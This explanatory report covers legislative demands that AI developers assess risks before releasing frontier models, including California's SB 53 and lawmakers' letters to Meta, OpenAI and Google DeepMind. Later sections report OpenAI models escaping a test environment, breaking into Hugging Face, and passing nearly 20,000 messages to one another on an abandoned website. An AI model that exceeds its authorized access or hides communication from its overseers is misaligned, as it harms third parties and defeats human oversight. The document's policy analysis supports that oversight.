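# Legislative Demands for Risk Assessment Before AI Models Are Released

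## What does "risk assessment before release" mean?

Risk assessment before release means working out what harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model could do, and whether the protections around it are good enough, before people outside the company that built it can use it. Legislators in the United States have pressed AI developers for this since 2023, at first mostly through letters and hearings, and later also through statutes. The European Union, China and South Korea have written their own rules. The demands fall on a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, because few others can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model.

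### Frontier models

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, during which a computer processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or explain a chemistry paper, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. That makes its risks harder to assess than those of a program that only reads X-rays.

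Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Because the models that fit that description change every few months, laws tend to use a numerical threshold instead. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, including later rounds of training (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Union's heavier duties start at a tenth of that, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computation is a convenient but rough measure. CSIS points out that more efficient methods could give a smaller model frontier abilities, and a rule based only on the operation count would then miss it.

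### Ways to release a model

Release can mean anything from offering a chatbot on a website to posting a file that anyone may download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The main steps differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
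| Closed | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | Everything |
| Hosted, as in a chatbot | Type requests and read the answers | Filter, monitor, change or withdraw the model |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes train the model further | The same, and limit or cut off individual customers |
| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and alter the model on their own computers | Offer newer versions and advice |
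| Fully open | The same, with the training data and code as well | Offer newer versions and advice |

A developer can also move along this scale over time, a practice called staged release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the usual sequence, in which a few trusted partners get access through an interface, then a wider public does, and the developer releases the weights last, if it is confident by then that they pose little risk. While the group is small, the developer can correct or withdraw the model with little disruption. OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms along the way. The plan can fail. Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and meant to release the weights later, but they leaked after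 12 days, as Solaiman recounts.

A leak of that kind is permanent, and so is a deliberate release of weights. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, counts this among the defining features of managing the risks of open weights. Websites that host the files can delete them, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The developer no longer sees what people do with the model and cannot make anyone install a fix. Users can train away the model's refusals, sometimes by accident, because even further training on harmless data can weaken them.

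Open weights let outside researchers examine the model directly, organizations keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of small languages adapt the model to their needs. The largest models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the added danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. They advise a developer planning an open release to set its warning levels lower, because it will have few ways to intervene afterwards, but they do not conclude that weights should stay closed.

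### One model, four tasks

Lawmakers often ask for "testing", "risk assessment", "safeguards" and "transparency" together, but these are different tasks. To see how they differ, suppose a company called Larkfield has just trained a model called Heron.

Larkfield first has specialists give Heron 100 exercises in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, with the model's refusals of such requests switched off. Heron completes 60. This test is an evaluation, which measures how Heron did on those exercises under those conditions.

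Someone then has to judge what a score of 60 means. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and the score alone gives neither. Larkfield has to ask who might use Heron for an attack, what skills and equipment they would still lack, how much damage they could do, and how much Heron adds to what they could already do with models on the market, which specialists call the marginal risk. It also needs a limit on how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and places the choice of limit in planning, the first stage. A company that picks its limit after seeing the score can always pick one that it passes. In risk management, "evaluation" means comparing a risk with that limit, while AI developers use the same word for the test.

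Suppose Larkfield's written rules require extra protection for any model that could give unskilled attackers substantial help, and its staff conclude that Heron might. The third job is to add safeguards. Larkfield trains Heron to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, monitors accounts for suspicious patterns and checks the identity of customers who want fewer restrictions. It then has to test Heron again, this time with people trying to get around the safeguards, and judge the remaining risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, says that developers' own safety frameworks commonly call for both rounds of testing. The remaining risk depends heavily on how Heron is released, because filters and account monitoring work only while it runs on Larkfield's computers, and don't protect copies that other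 people run from downloaded weights. The same result of 60 out of 100 could therefore support releasing Heron through an interface but rule out offering it as a download.

Finally, Larkfield publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards. This has become common practice. Some details will be missing, sometimes for good reason. For example, a full account of how testers got past the safeguards would help attackers.

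If a law required only testing, Larkfield could record its 60 and put Heron on sale the same afternoon. If a law required only publication, Larkfield could comply by candidly reporting high risk and weak protection. A duty only to add safeguards would leave open how many are enough. The decision to release is a further step that none of the four covers, and Larkfield makes it unless a law takes it away. SB 53 separates these matters fairly carefully. In AGORA's copy, a large developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities, how it applies protections in response, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A separate clause requires the developer to publish a report on each new model.

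### Before which release?

Larkfield's own engineers would probably have used Heron before any customer did. Developers increasingly use their strongest models for AI research inside the company, where outside oversight is limited, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues wrote in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). So "release" in such a rule could mean at least three things: the start of internal deployment, the first access for selected partners, or the opening to the public.

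For most products, testing just before public release is early enough. A car can't hit a pedestrian before it leaves the factory, and crash tests before sale catch most of the important problems. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI is different because it can cause harm before release. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model itself, working as an agent with access to company systems, can pursue goals that nobody gave it. Shutting down a public service ends misuse by customers, and stopping internal use ends misuse by staff, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, still considers tests before public release necessary but objects to relying on them alone. It wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread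 internal use at the latest.

In July 2026 OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes much of the activity to a "highly capable, internal-only research model". A duty to assess risk that began at public release would have come too late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that Europe's rules may not cover the research model. The case supports METR's point about timing but also complicates its remedy, because the break-in happened during a safety test and earlier testing helps only if the test environment contains the models.

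Access for selected partners is the least clear-cut of the three. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Mythos to a small set of vetted organizations because of the model's ability to find security flaws. Whether a step like that counts as a release depends on the wording of the law. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, but not when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Larkfield would therefore have to publish its report by the day it let a bank use Heron to check the bank's software, but not if it lent Heron to an outside laboratory for testing. For internal use, the California law has a separate, less public process in which large developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another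 reasonable schedule. Other legal texts define deployment more loosely. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use.

### Common ground, and how hard a demand can press

CSIS compared nine frameworks and found four measures in all of them. The developer writes a safety framework that describes how it will handle severe risks across its models. It publishes that framework, often with redactions. It also assesses the risks of a particular model and takes measures to reduce them. A company could publish its framework without revealing how any one model scored, so a system card, which reports those results, is a separate demand.

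The consensus is weaker than nine out of nine suggests. The list contains three state measures that had passed by June 2026 (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315), two bills still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that the governor vetoed. The other three are a chapter of the EU's code of practice, a pledge that companies signed at a summit in Seoul, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote to influence legislators. CSIS itself attributes much of the overlap to the same companies, academics and campaign groups having worked on several of these texts. The texts also differ in which models and harms they cover. The American bills concentrate on catastrophic risk, which in SB 53 means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU code adds harms such as large-scale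 manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

The texts differ most in how much choice they leave the company, and here it helps to put the possible demands in order, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A letter puts questions to a company, as two US senators did to Meta in 2023 about its LLaMA model.
2. A hearing puts such questions to a company's representatives in person and on the record.
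3. A voluntary pledge has the company promise certain conduct, as 16 developers did in Seoul in May 2024, with no authority able to enforce it.
4. A disclosure duty makes the company publish or file an account of its rules and assessments, with penalties if it fails to or lies.
5. A mandatory test obliges the company to examine the model, or to have outsiders examine it, whether or not it would have chosen to.
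6. An approval requirement forbids release until a public authority, or a body acting for it, agrees.

The list ranks demands by how much they compel developers, but a developer may act cautiously even when the demand is weak. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was consistent with the Seoul pledge, whose signatories promised to hold back models that pose unacceptable risks. But no authority could have compelled that decision, and CSIS observes that another company might have decided differently for commercial reasons. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have legally required developers to keep high-risk models off the market. That requirement, which was dropped from the final text, falls somewhere between the fifth and sixth demands on the list because it would have forbidden some releases without making every developer wait for permission.

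## What have lawmakers' letters asked AI companies?

Lawmakers' letters have little legal force, but lawmakers can use them to ask companies precise questions and set a deadline for answers. In one of the most detailed early letters about AI, sent on June 6, 2023, two senators asked Meta how it had assessed the risks of its language model LLaMA before letting outsiders download it. In later letters, lawmakers asked about independent testers and government access and, by 2026, about models that had caused damage before their release.

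### How LLaMA spread

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a model for researchers. It decided on access case by case, according to MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*, and hoped the researchers would help with known faults such as bias and made-up facts. Approved researchers could download the weights, whereas OpenAI and Google kept theirs on their own computers. Within about a week, the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network where anyone could copy it.

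Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In their letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, they put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had distributed the model with so few protections that it should have known the model would spread (Senator Hawley's office, 2023).

The senators' main charge was that Meta had apparently "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment in advance of release". They inferred this from Meta's research paper and model card, which gave few details of testing or of steps to prevent abuse, apart from technical measurements of bias. OpenAI had published much more about GPT-4. Sparse documentation is weak evidence on its own, since a company can assess a risk and publish nothing about it. The senators had better evidence that LLaMA's safeguards were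 poor. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA also produced answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

### The nine questions

The senators gave Meta nine days, until June 15, to answer nine questions:

1. Before the release, how did Meta assess the likelihood that LLaMA would spread beyond its authorized users, and the consequences if it did? The senators also wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved, how it vetted them, what it did to prevent a leak and whom it consulted.
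2. What has Meta done since then to limit the damage and to track how people use the model?
3. What did it do during and after training to keep LLaMA from helping with fraud, self-harm or cybercrime?
4. Has it changed its policies on sharing models, and what has it learned?
5. Did it consider safer kinds of access, such as an API or a restricted environment run by Meta, and when does it think full access is necessary?
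6. Does it have rules for when a model should stay private, based for example on its abilities or size?
7. How does it judge risks and precautions before any public release, and can it publish something like GPT-4's system card?
8. Did it train LLaMA on data from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp?
9. When does it use its users' personal data for AI research?

In question 1, the senators asked about likelihood and consequences, the two parts of a risk assessment, but only for a leak of LLaMA. In question 7, they asked how Meta assesses the risks of any public release. In question 6, they asked what level of capability would lead Meta to hold a model back, a threshold that developers now include in their safety frameworks. They did not ask whether anyone outside Meta had tested LLaMA for dangerous abilities, or whether the government should have seen it first.

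### The case for open models, and Meta's response

Blumenthal and Hawley also made a case for open models. They wrote that open access lets a larger community find and fix weaknesses, lets researchers study a complete model in ways that closed systems such as GPT-4 don't readily allow, and makes it harder for a few large companies to control the field. Against these benefits, the senators cited past abuse. People had used the open model Stable Diffusion to make pornographic deepfakes, mostly of women, but criminals had also used the closed ChatGPT to produce malware and phishing campaigns. Since people had misused both kinds of model, the senators' argument rested on the control a developer gives up by letting others download the weights.

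Several critics replied that LLaMA added little to the danger. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that the model was smaller and less capable than the leading ones and that its release was not an unacceptable risk. He added that an institute in the United Arab Emirates had released an even better open model, so holding LLaMA back would have made little difference. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company ran a project to reproduce LLaMA's training data, said that spammers had much cheaper tools. These arguments about marginal risk are persuasive for spam, but less so as a defense of a missing assessment, because Meta would have needed one to find out how large the marginal risk was. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected to the letter itself because he saw an unspoken "or else" in it.

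No formal reply from Meta seems to be public. Zuckerberg declined to comment, but told staff that week that Meta was still committed to an open approach to AI research. A week later, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing the next version of LLaMA for commercial use.

Blumenthal brought up the letter at a hearing on July 25, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He said the second version of LLaMA had come with more documentation of its safety work, but he suspected that business decisions were driving Meta's agenda. He did not mention a reply. The letter may have contributed to the better documentation, but Meta had also just made safety pledges at the White House with six other companies, so it is hard to credit the senators alone. At the same hearing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the risks of the open models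 released so far "relatively limited" but said he worried about where things were going. On that view, the critics were right about LLaMA, but the senators still had good reason to want an answer to question 6 before more capable models arrived.

### Asking companies about their promises

In August 2023 Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to 13 AI companies, including the seven that had signed the White House pledges. According to *Senate Intelligence Chair Probes AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, his main objection was that the pledges applied only to the more powerful models, although people could also misuse or steal weaker ones. He asked companies that had not taken part, among them Apple, Midjourney and Mistral AI, what they were doing about safety, security and transparency. No replies to these letters seem to be public,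 though Warner's office has posted company replies on other subjects. In one of these, Makanju (2024), an OpenAI vice president, told him within 15 days how the company was approaching that year's elections.

On July 22, 2024, five senators, including Warner and led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent OpenAI 12 questions. The Washington Post's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) reports that employees had warned that the company rushed safety testing of its model GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), therefore covered testing in more depth than the one to Meta. The senators asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, and whether it planned to involve such experts in its testing and governance. They also asked the company to commit to giving US agencies its next foundation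 model to test before deployment.

The lawmakers asked how large a problem would have to become before OpenAI's monitoring was "highly likely" to catch it. To answer, OpenAI would have to indicate how much its monitoring could miss, which a company can leave out of even a long description of its monitoring. They also asked about protection against theft of the models, OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and contracts that discouraged former employees from criticizing the company.

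OpenAI replied on July 31, almost two weeks early. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company was committed to rigorous safety measures "at every stage of our process", Bloomberg (2024) reported. He repeated the 20% promise, now spread over several years, and said that OpenAI would not enforce the contract terms except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other, according to NDTV's version of the story. Kwon stopped short of the commitment to government testing that the senators had requested, writing that OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, early access to its next model.

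A week later two other Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, asked OpenAI to clarify what the reply had left vague. Kwon had written that a Deployment Safety Board would approve the release of models above a certain capability level. Warren and Trahan (2024) asked what that level was, how the board reached its decisions, and whether the agreement with the Institute would let it delay or halt a release. They also asked for an account of every product that had bypassed safety review, because Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board approved it. OpenAI does not seem to have answered them publicly.

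### Missing and late safety reports

In 2025 the complaints turned to safety reports that companies had promised but published late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, although it had pledged at the White House to publish a report with every major new model (Fortune, 2025). A six-page card appeared three weeks later. One governance expert called it "meager", according to *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate".

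Sixty members of the British Parliament accused Google DeepMind on August 29 of breaking the pledge it had signed in Seoul. They did so in an open letter, not an official inquiry. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that the activist group PauseAI published the letter and that the group's members had emailed their representatives to collect signatures. TIME reported that the signers, who included former defence secretary Des Browne, warned that the release "sets a dangerous precedent".

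UK lawmakers asked Google DeepMind to clarify its commitments on deployment and on cooperation with government testers, and to publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). The request about deployment mattered because Google had first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview", and a company that doesn't count a preview as deployment can delay its safety report while the public is using the model. Google said that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after the public release, so the Institute's findings could not have affected the decision to release it.

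In December 2025, Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford and Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Chris Coons wrote to eight AI companies. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), from Senator Britt's office, lists the recipients as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Character.AI and Luka. The senators started from cases of chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves, and argued that if companies can't manage risks as well understood as these, there is reason to doubt that they can manage harder ones.

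*Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, from Senator Schatz's office, compares system cards to nutrition labels and lists their faults. Some aren't available when the product is released, they have no standard format, and companies often fail to update them while a model is in use. Developers also decide for themselves which releases are major enough to need a full report. The senators asked for 11 commitments, including one to work with outside experts on safety evaluations, and set a deadline of January 8, 2026.

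NBC News' *Senators ask AI companies to commit to safety disclosures, citing teen suicides* reported the companies' first responses, which revealed little. Anthropic and Meta pointed to their transparency websites, Microsoft declined to comment, and Character.AI said it was reviewing the letter. The other four companies did not immediately respond. These responses were to a journalist, and no formal replies to the senators seem to be public.

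### After the Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted the most demanding letters so far. On August 10, 29 members of the House, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 23 questions, most of them in several parts, and asked it to publish the logs of the incident within two weeks. Many of the questions in the letter, released by Representative Casar's office (2026), cover the attack hour by hour. The members also asked what OpenAI knew beforehand, including how and when it had classified the models under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. They asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had gone beyond its authorized limits. They also asked whether OpenAI's next public model belonged to the same family, and whether it would go through any new safety checks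 before release.

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. It referred the members to already public material, including a conference talk, its own blog post and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and gave OpenAI until September 15 to send a better one. OpenAI had not released the logs. The outside investigators had worked under supervision for six days, on data that ended on July 13 and left out earlier activity in May. A footnote in the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. OpenAI had also not said how it classified the models, so Congress could not tell whether the company had assessed them properly before the test. Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted to learn roughly the same thing from Meta three years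 earlier.

Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI himself in early September and focused on the investigation. In *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, from his Senate office, he asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested. Citing a newspaper report, he wrote that they saw data from only one week, while Casar puts the period at about two and a half weeks. In either case, OpenAI set the limits on an investigation of itself. Blumenthal also asked why OpenAI had gone on to release a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, when by its own account the model was harder to monitor. He asked for answers by September 24 and said the case showed the need for mandatory independent audits.

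On September 10, Hawley opened his own investigation. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. A company spokesman told the Associated Press that OpenAI had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). In August, other senators had written to the Trump administration about its reviews of frontier models, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

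### From 2023 to 2026

The table sorts the main letters by subject. A dash means the subject was not among a letter's main requests. Warner's 2023 letters don't fit these columns because they dealt mostly with the reach of the White House pledges.

| Letter | Prior assessment | Safeguards | Outside testing | Government access | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley to Meta, June 2023 | Risk of a leak; general method | Against leaks and misuse | – | – | How people were using LLaMA |
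| Schatz and four others to OpenAI, July 2024 | Plans for keeping the White House pledges | Against theft of models | Whether experts test before release | Testing of the next model | Methods, findings, and how much they miss |
| Warren and Trahan to OpenAI, August 2024 | Steps in the review, and products that skipped it | – | – | Whether a federal institute could stop a release | – |
| UK parliamentarians to Google DeepMind, August 2025 | Timeline for safety reports | – | Its absence from the first report | Role of government testers | – |
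| Schatz, Britt and two others to eight companies, December 2025 | Prompt and consistent reports | Protection of users | Work with outside experts | – | Updated reports on models in use |
| Casar and 28 others to OpenAI, August 2026 | Risk level assigned before the test | Whether they were in place | – | What OpenAI had told agencies | Monitoring of unreleased models |
| Blumenthal to OpenAI, September 2026 | Reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra | How the models got around them | Limits on the investigators | – | Whether Astra is harder to oversee |

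In 2023 the senators could compare Meta with little except another company's system card. By 2026 lawmakers could cite a developer's own rules. The House members noted that in February OpenAI had released a model it rated as high-risk for cybersecurity without certain safeguards that its framework prescribed. OpenAI's reason was that the model could not act independently for long periods, but the company had also acknowledged having no robust test for that ability. Such a specific question is hard to dismiss, but lawmakers could ask it only because OpenAI had published a detailed framework, and they have less to cite when a company makes fewer commitments.

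Blumenthal and Hawley worried about spammers and fraudsters getting hold of a model after its release, but the 2026 letters concerned a danger from the model itself during a test inside the company. The House members therefore asked about the monitoring of models that no customer had used. Most of the questions to Meta could be answered with a description of its policies, but the House members asked OpenAI for logs, instructions given to the models and counts of incidents, which outsiders could compare with the company's account.

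The replies changed much less. In 2024 OpenAI replied largely with commitments and descriptions of procedures, and in 2026 it pointed mainly to documents it had already published. Lawmakers learned many of the most awkward facts elsewhere. Employees and reporters revealed the hurried testing of GPT-4o, and METR and Redwood found that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Independent researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had left nearly 20,000 messages for one another on an abandoned German website.

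## What can a letter or a hearing compel?

OpenAI did not break the law by leaving some of the House members' questions about the Hugging Face breach unanswered. Casar and his colleagues wrote as individual members of Congress, who can ask for information but not compel it. The power to compel answers belongs mainly to committees, which rarely start by using it.

### From a request to a subpoena

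Any senator or representative can write to a company. Individual members may also investigate on their own initiative but generally can't issue subpoenas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). If the company refuses, the member can complain in public, write again or ask a committee to take over. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that the August letter to OpenAI and a companion letter to Anthropic had 51 signers between them, all House Democrats, who also called for hearings. They were in the minority party, so they chaired no committee that could hold one.

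A committee chair's letter can look much the same, and the company may still decline to answer it, but the chair may be able to follow up with a subpoena. In his September investigation, Hawley wrote to OpenAI as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, asking 16 questions and setting a deadline of October 1 (Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026)). He wrote that OpenAI had known by May that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards, and that in early July its leaders had approved restarting the evaluations "without understanding what the agents were doing" (International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026)).

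Committees usually prefer voluntary cooperation because it is quicker, and many requests succeed at least in part. When they fail, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House chairs can issue one alone after notifying or consulting the committee's senior minority member. Most Senate chairs need that member's consent or a committee vote. The Congressional Research Service lists only two exceptions to the Senate practice, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Hawley's subcommittee belongs to the same committee, but the exception doesn't cover it. Some committees let their subcommittees authorize subpoenas and others don't expressly do so, according to the service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*.

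A subpoena must serve a legislative purpose and fall within the committee's jurisdiction. An inquiry into how companies test AI models would probably meet the first requirement easily, since Congress could legislate on the subject. A company that receives a subpoena generally can't sue to block it. To challenge it, the company has to refuse to comply, risk the consequences, and raise its objections then. If a committee instead demanded OpenAI's records from a cloud provider, OpenAI could sue the provider to keep it from complying.

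Business secrecy is a weak defense, because committees do not consider themselves bound even by attorney-client privilege, though they often respect it. A witness who is willing to talk but worries about a duty of confidentiality may want a "friendly subpoena," which provides legal cover. This could help an outside tester who has signed a nondisclosure agreement with a developer.

### What happens after a refusal

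A witness who willfully ignores a subpoena, or appears but refuses to answer a relevant question, commits a misdemeanor. The U.S. Code's *Refusal of witness to testify or produce papers* (2024) sets the penalty at one to twelve months in jail and a fine of $100 to $1,000, but a later sentencing law allows fines of up to $100,000. The committee reports the refusal to the full House or Senate, which in practice votes on it. The presiding officer then sends the case to a federal prosecutor.

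The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. The law requires the prosecutor to bring the case before a grand jury, but the executive branch has long claimed a right to decline. Even a conviction may not produce the documents, because the penalty punishes the refusal and doesn't enforce the original demand.

A civil suit is a better way to get information. The committee asks a federal court to declare that the company must comply, and if the company loses and still refuses, it is in contempt of court. A statute expressly lets the Senate bring such a suit, while the House relies on court decisions that leave its position less certain. In principle, either chamber can also have its sergeant at arms detain a witness, but neither seems to have done so since the 1930s.

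Enforcing a subpoena can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and interviewed him in June 2021, after a settlement. A private company has fewer constitutional arguments than a president's lawyer, so its case might move faster. But AI developers now release major models every few months, so a committee that had to go to court over one model's risk assessment could easily get it after the company had replaced the model.

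### When a false answer is a crime

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the first section, writes to lawmakers that it tested its model Heron for hacking ability before release, knowing that it did not. Whether this lie to Congress is a crime depends largely on who asked for the information.

The main law on false statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001, applies even to statements not made under oath. It covers investigations and reviews under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, and carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. It would probably cover a lie to Hawley's subcommittee, even in a letter, but probably not a lie to Casar's group, because the group's members were not acting for a committee. A false reply to the group could still make Larkfield liable under consumer-protection or securities law if customers or investors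 relied on it.

Perjury requires a willful falsehood, told under oath, about something that matters to the inquiry. Enough committee members must also be present for the testimony, normally two in the House and one in the Senate. A third law makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a committee's inquiry, for example by destroying documents. These laws give lawmakers little help with the most common problem, a reply that is true but vague.

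Congress can't prosecute anyone under these laws, but it can recommend prosecution by referring a person to the Justice Department. On December 3, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, of having "demonstrably lied to Congress" at a hearing on export controls that day. She said she would start asking other members of the Banking Committee about referring him, according to Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026). Her accusation remains unproven.

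### What a hearing adds

On May 16, 2023, three weeks before Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta, their subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, under oath. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it and was not yet training GPT-5. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write, Altman suggested an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety standards that included tests for dangerous abilities.

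Altman had testified voluntarily, and nothing he said bound OpenAI or stopped him from changing his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may have had good reasons for the change, but because his earlier answers were in a public transcript, anyone could see it and ask him to explain it.

A witness has to respond to follow-up questions, while the recipient of a letter can choose which parts to answer, so a hearing can produce admissions that a company would not put in a letter. *Jensen Huang’s Lawyers Are Groaning After Yesterday* (Kuo, 2026) recounts that Huang conceded at the December 3 hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, which he and the company had long denied. Two days earlier, House committee leaders had questioned him behind closed doors for almost 12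 hours. Senator Warren also pressed him on his earlier claim to Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to one customer, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The same method would work for a company's claims about its safety tests.

Public hearings are often too short for going through technical documents. Members ask questions in turn, each for a fixed time, and a practiced witness can use up much of it. A deposition, a formal interview under oath, gives committee staff longer. It usually happens in private, which may also make the witness more candid. The House has authorized nearly all its standing committees to take depositions in the current Congress, while fewer Senate committees can.

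A hearing is also much less useful if the company doesn't attend. On September 30, 2026, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that, according to Hawley, Altman declined an invitation. OpenAI's answers to Hawley's 16 questions were due the day after the hearing, so senators could not have questioned Altman about them even if he had attended.

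The senators heard from outsiders instead. Chris Painter, the president of METR, which had helped investigate the breach, testified about it and similar risks across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, estimated about a 50% chance that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Hawley used the hearing to argue that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. The senators got a public account of the danger and some ideas for legislation, but they learned little from OpenAI itself.

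Executives can also meet lawmakers informally. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, reports that Altman was due to meet Senator Warner in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Such a meeting may be franker than a hearing, but it leaves no public transcript for other lawmakers to use.

### Agencies that can demand answers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can order companies to file written reports under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer chatbots as companions, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI. Among other things, it asked how they tested for harm to children before and after release.

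When the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It sent one to OpenAI in July 2023, about five weeks after the senators' letter to Meta, and the Washington Post published a copy. The FTC asked, among other things, how OpenAI assessed risk before releasing a new language model. OpenAI was legally required to answer, unlike Meta when the senators asked it nearly the same question.

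State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer-protection laws. In August 2025, Ken Paxton of Texas sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI to learn whether they had misled children by presenting chatbots as a source of mental health care. In Texas, a company can ask a court to narrow or cancel such a demand, but hiding or falsifying documents to evade one is punishable by up to a year in jail.

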